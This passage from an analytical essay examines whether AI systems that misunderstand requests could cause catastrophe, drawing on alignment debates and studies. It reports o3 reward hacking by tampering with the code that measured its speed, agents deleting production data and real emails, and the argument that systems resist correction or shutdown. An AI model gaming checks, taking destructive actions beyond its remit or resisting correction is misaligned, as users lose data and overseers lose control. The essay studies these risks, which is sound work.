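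Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that a machine can understand what people want without having that as its goal. He argued that programmers can't just tell it to do what they mean, because they first have to build that goal into an early version that may be too simple to understand it. By the time the system understands what they mean, it may have no reason to change its goal. The reply relies on what Bostrom (2012) calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

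Some evidence now suggests that a model can understand what a user wants without being motivated to do it. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR described OpenAI's o3 cheating on programming tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that measured its speed. METR then asked the model ten times whether this was what the user had intended, and it said no every time. The model may have recognised this only when asked, but it was evidently able to understand the request.

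Bensinger's reply supports the view that a superintelligent machine could be dangerous, but not the first premise, because a machine that knows what people meant and does something else hasn't misunderstood them. If the argument is about misunderstanding, Pinker and Loosemore have a strong objection, since a system clever enough to be dangerous should rarely make a mistake as crude as the dopamine drip.

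The objection doesn't rule out less obvious mistakes. Loosemore assumes that a system confused about what people want would be confused about everything, but an agent can learn chemistry from textbooks and experiments without learning how one tax software company defines churn. Kimball's statistician was an expert and still solved the wrong problem. Greater intelligence should prevent misreadings that common sense can expose, but it should prevent fewer of those that depend on something only the requester knows.

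#### Misunderstanding as a failure of competence

Christiano defines an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. A system that buys apples because it wrongly thinks its operator prefers them to oranges is still aligned. The mistake is one of competence, and a system that knew its operator better would be less likely to make it. An aligned system would also try to judge when a question is worth asking.

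On this view, progress should reduce misreadings without special effort. The rising scores on HiL-Bench are consistent with that, although developers may have trained their models specifically to ask questions. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah adds that a system trying to help will still make mistakes, but those mistakes are much less likely to cause human extinction.

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't limit how much damage a mistake can do. One of Christiano's own examples of a mistake an aligned system might make is accidentally building an unaligned one. And even if each new model makes fewer mistakes, we can infer little from that about the worst case if people keep handing over larger tasks.

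#### What language models' grasp of values shows

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could give sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant. Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic.

Barnett separates two problems: producing an explicit function that can judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and making a powerful system care about maximising that function. He says MIRI used to treat both as hard, and that GPT-4 had come close to solving the first, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get a usable answer. As evidence of the earlier view, he quotes a 2017 talk in which MIRI's Nate Soares discussed the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room when Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. Soares called this "pretty realistic"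 as a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future systems to fail at anything like the cauldron task.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human values matters because the system's preferences would have to capture all of it, which is harder to achieve than having its predictions capture it. He also wouldn't use a model's account of ordinary morality to govern a superintelligence. He would want the system to have properties such as a preference for low impact, which people lack and so don't demonstrate in the text that models learn from.

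Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of expecting superintelligent systems to misunderstand people. Others in the discussion debated how much it helps to have a usable judge of outcomes. One commenter pointed out that a program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what is good, and that nobody thinks this would solve alignment. Another replied that the person on the phone would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

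Much of the dispute is about what MIRI used to believe, which hardly matters here. Barnett has the stronger case on the relevant point, because a system that grasps ordinary human values before it becomes very powerful is less likely to misread a request disastrously. Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting what people value and preferring it is also sound, but it concerns a system that understands people and pursues something else.

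A model's judgement of outcomes is also limited, even if the model is well-meaning, because it can judge only the outcome that somebody describes to it. The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had guessed its deletion would affect only the test environment. If it had asked a perfect judge of human values whether to delete an unneeded test volume, the judge might well have said yes.

### Whether competence survives a wrong goal

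A system that has misunderstood its objective might also fail to achieve the one it mistakenly pursues. In a large project, suppliers ask questions and customers complain, so a plan based on a mistake may soon stop working. *The Hot Mess of AI* also found that models' failures became less consistent the longer the models worked. If systems with wrong goals usually pursued them poorly, the second premise would rarely hold.

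*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) showed that a system can stay skilful while pursuing the wrong thing. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent avoided obstacles as well as before but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but in training the agent could earn it either by seeking the coin or by simply going right.

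The failure became much less common when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. In another game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys. They had trained where keys were scarce, so when keys were plentiful they collected more than they could use.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found similar failures in other systems, including Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it worked examples of arithmetic expressions that each contained two unknown values. Each example showed the model's questions about those values and then its calculation of the answer. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, it still produced a needless question, such as what the number 6 was. It seems to have learned that the task always includes a question.

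Nobody told the CoinRun agent what the coin was for, so it didn't misread an instruction, and Gopher's mistake was harmless. These results show only that the second premise is possible. Incidents and tests in which recent agents efficiently carried out unwanted deletions are stronger evidence. None of this evidence shows that an agent could pursue a misread objective for years while people tried to stop it.

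Some versions of the argument assume that one system has an enormous lead in power. According to a summary of Bostrom's book published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, even a minor error in the goals of a superintelligent system with a decisive advantage over everyone else could cause disaster. No existing system has such an advantage, and if several systems of similar strength existed, they might keep one another in check. But a system can cause disaster without overpowering anyone if people have already given it control of something important, as Wiener's war planners did.

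### Whether a small mistake can be far worse than the goal

Most misunderstandings of a task are small. The developer who asked for numbered pages and got endless scrolling still had a working page and could ask for another. If an agent's idea of a task is close to the right one, one would expect the result to be nearly as good as the one intended, which makes the third premise look unlikely.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modelled a person who cares about several features of the world but gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. All the features compete for limited resources. The paper showed mathematically that, under certain conditions, a machine that keeps optimising this incomplete objective eventually makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

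A simple example shows why. Suppose someone cares about two things, $a$ and $b$, which share 10 units of resources, and their utility is

$$U = \ln a + \ln b$$

At the start, $a$ and $b$ each have 2 units and the other 6 are idle, so $U$ is 1.39. A machine told to increase $a$ first uses the idle units. With $a$ at 8 and $b$ still at 2, $U$ rises to 2.77 and the machine looks helpful. It then takes units from $b$. When $a$ reaches 9.9 and $b$ falls to 0.1, $U$ is about zero, and when $b$ falls to 0.001, $U$ is −4.6. That last step adds almost nothing to $a$ but takes nearly all the person had left of $b$.

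The early improvement would encourage the owner to let the machine continue. But the collapse depends on the machine continuing indefinitely, and an agent with a bounded task, such as deleting churned accounts, stops when it has deleted everything on its list. The third premise is more plausible for objectives without an end point, such as increasing a company's growth or a country's security. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that the outcome improves if the person can update the objective as the machine works.

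#### Stronger agents with the wrong reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents do worse when their training reward is wrong. They used four simulated settings (traffic control, pandemic policy, blood sugar management and an Atari game) and nine faulty rewards. They made agents more capable through changes such as larger neural networks or longer training.

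In one traffic simulation, the true aim was a short average commute, but the reward was based on average speed. Small networks learned to merge cars smoothly from a ramp onto a highway. Larger ones learned to stop a car on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic fast and left everyone behind that car waiting. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and did worse at the true aim. This didn't happen with every faulty reward, but where it did, the change was sometimes abrupt, so tests of slightly weaker agents would have given little warning.

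This is the clearest early experiment in which capability made a wrong objective more harmful. A later test with language models had a less alarming result. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained other models to imitate its ratings, and then trained language models to score well with the imitators. The stand-in's ratings of the language models rose at first and later fell, as in the example with $a$ and $b$. The larger language model gained less from this training but didn't over-optimise more. Both studies are from 2022, so they are better evidence about how the effect works than about how large it is in current agents.

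#### Why a wrong reward isn't a misread instruction

These experiments put the error into the training process. A misread instruction differs in ways that mostly make it less dangerous.

| | Wrong training reward | Misread instruction |
|---|---|---|
| What the error affects | The behaviour the system learns | The agent's idea of one task |
| How thoroughly the system exploits it | Training can search for anything that raises the reward, over a huge number of attempts | The agent usually gets one run, and isn't looking for a gap |
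| Whether an explanation helps | Not for the agents in the simulations, which had no language | Often, if the agent hasn't finished |
| What else limits the agent | Only what the reward happens to include | Rules and values that the model learned in training |

The last row matters most for the third premise. The Outcome Pump blows up the building because it has no other values. A language model that misreads "churned" still has an ordinary person's idea of what else to avoid, and it would very probably recognise that something was wrong if its plan required blowing up a building. But its other values don't protect the customers whose accounts it wrongly deletes, because deleting accounts is a normal thing to do.

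The analogy with training is closer when an agent spends a whole run improving a number. Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its cloud costs, and the agent takes this to mean lowering the monthly bill. It may try hundreds of changes and keep those that lower the bill, including some that remove backups. The agent is searching for whatever improves the wrong measure, much as training does, and a stronger agent will search better.

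### From a lost database to a catastrophe

Suppose a government tells an agent to stop paying benefits to inactive claimants, by which it means people who have died or moved abroad. The agent takes "inactive" to mean anyone who hasn't contacted the benefits office for 90 days, and stops paying three million people.

This is the same mistake as in the case of the churned users, but it is worse because of where the agent was working. An agent with authority only to draft a list could have done no harm by itself. The agent's scale matters too, since a clerk who misread the order the same way might have stopped only a few dozen payments before someone complained. The office can restart the payments the same day, but it can't reverse an eviction or give someone back a week of missed medicine. The harm grows until someone connects the flood of phone calls with the agent's definition.

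This would be a national disaster, but far less severe than the failures Bostrom calls "malignant" in *Superintelligence 12*, which involve human extinction. A misreading could cause such a failure only if all four features were extreme at once, as in Wiener's war machine, which controls weapons that can destroy a country before anyone could understand the machine's reasoning. Few systems combine these features, and people decide whether to build such systems.

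#### Whether people would catch it

Pinker also doubts that people clever enough to build such a system would give it control of the world without testing it. This is the best objection to the fourth premise. Most misreadings show up while they are still small, and companies that lose data usually add safeguards, as Railway did.

*Superintelligence 12* gives Bostrom's reply that a malignant failure leaves no chance to try again. People learn from mistakes they survive, and a system can pass every small test and still fail at full scale. For example, OpenClaw followed Summer Yue's instructions on a test inbox for weeks before it deleted emails from her real one.

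Several layers of checks help less than they seem to if they tend to miss the same misreadings. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of misreadings. If they miss them independently, only 0.1% get through all three. But if half of the misreadings each check misses are missed by all three, because everyone has the same wrong idea of the request, at least 5% get through. That is at least 50 times as many, even though each check still misses only 10%.

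Another reason to expect correction to fail, in the older argument, is that the system would resist it. Bostrom argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, because these help with almost anything. Russell expects a machine with a fixed objective to act in advance to prevent anyone from stopping it from achieving that objective. Yudkowsky's story illustrates this with the Outcome Pump, a device that strongly avoids futures in which the user presses its Emergency Regret Button. One way to avoid those futures is to kill the user, and a burning beam falls on the user as they reach for the button.

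An agent that has honestly misread a request has much less reason to resist correction. If it wants to do what the user asked, a correction helps it succeed. It may still obstruct correction unintentionally, for instance by treating a blocked command as a technical fault to work around, or another agent's legitimate work as sabotage. Such behaviour has already done damage, but a clear explanation should end it unless the system understood the request all along.

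### If systems accept correction

If developers managed to build powerful systems that always stop and change course when someone corrects them, this would remove the most frightening part of the older argument. Honest misunderstanding would remain a threat, because such a system could still do serious harm before anyone corrected it. The danger would come from speed, mistakes that nobody recognises, and decisions that people can't reverse.

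Some changes could also make people less likely to offer a correction. Russell points out that people's preferences change with experience, and a machine might gradually shape them into ones that are easier to satisfy. He is thinking mainly of machines that would gain from doing so, but a machine that misunderstood its task could have a similar effect by accident. If an agent designs a school curriculum around a mistaken idea of what the parents wanted, the pupils may grow up thinking that a curriculum should be like that, and few people would then see anything to correct.

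The obvious safeguard is for the system to avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until it is sure what people want. Shah expects that a system trying to help would see the need for this fairly easily. The researcher Wei Dai has questioned whether it could tell which actions to avoid. No action can be reversed in every detail, so an action has to count as "reversible" if people can get back what they care about, and the system may be wrong about what that is.

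The benefits agent could make this mistake. It may regard stopping a payment as reversible, because the office can pay the money later, and so see no need to ask first. Someone who knows how claimants live would know that they can lose their home after a week without money. That person could require approval before the agent stops more than a hundred payments in a day, and the rule would work even if the agent did not understand the reason for it.
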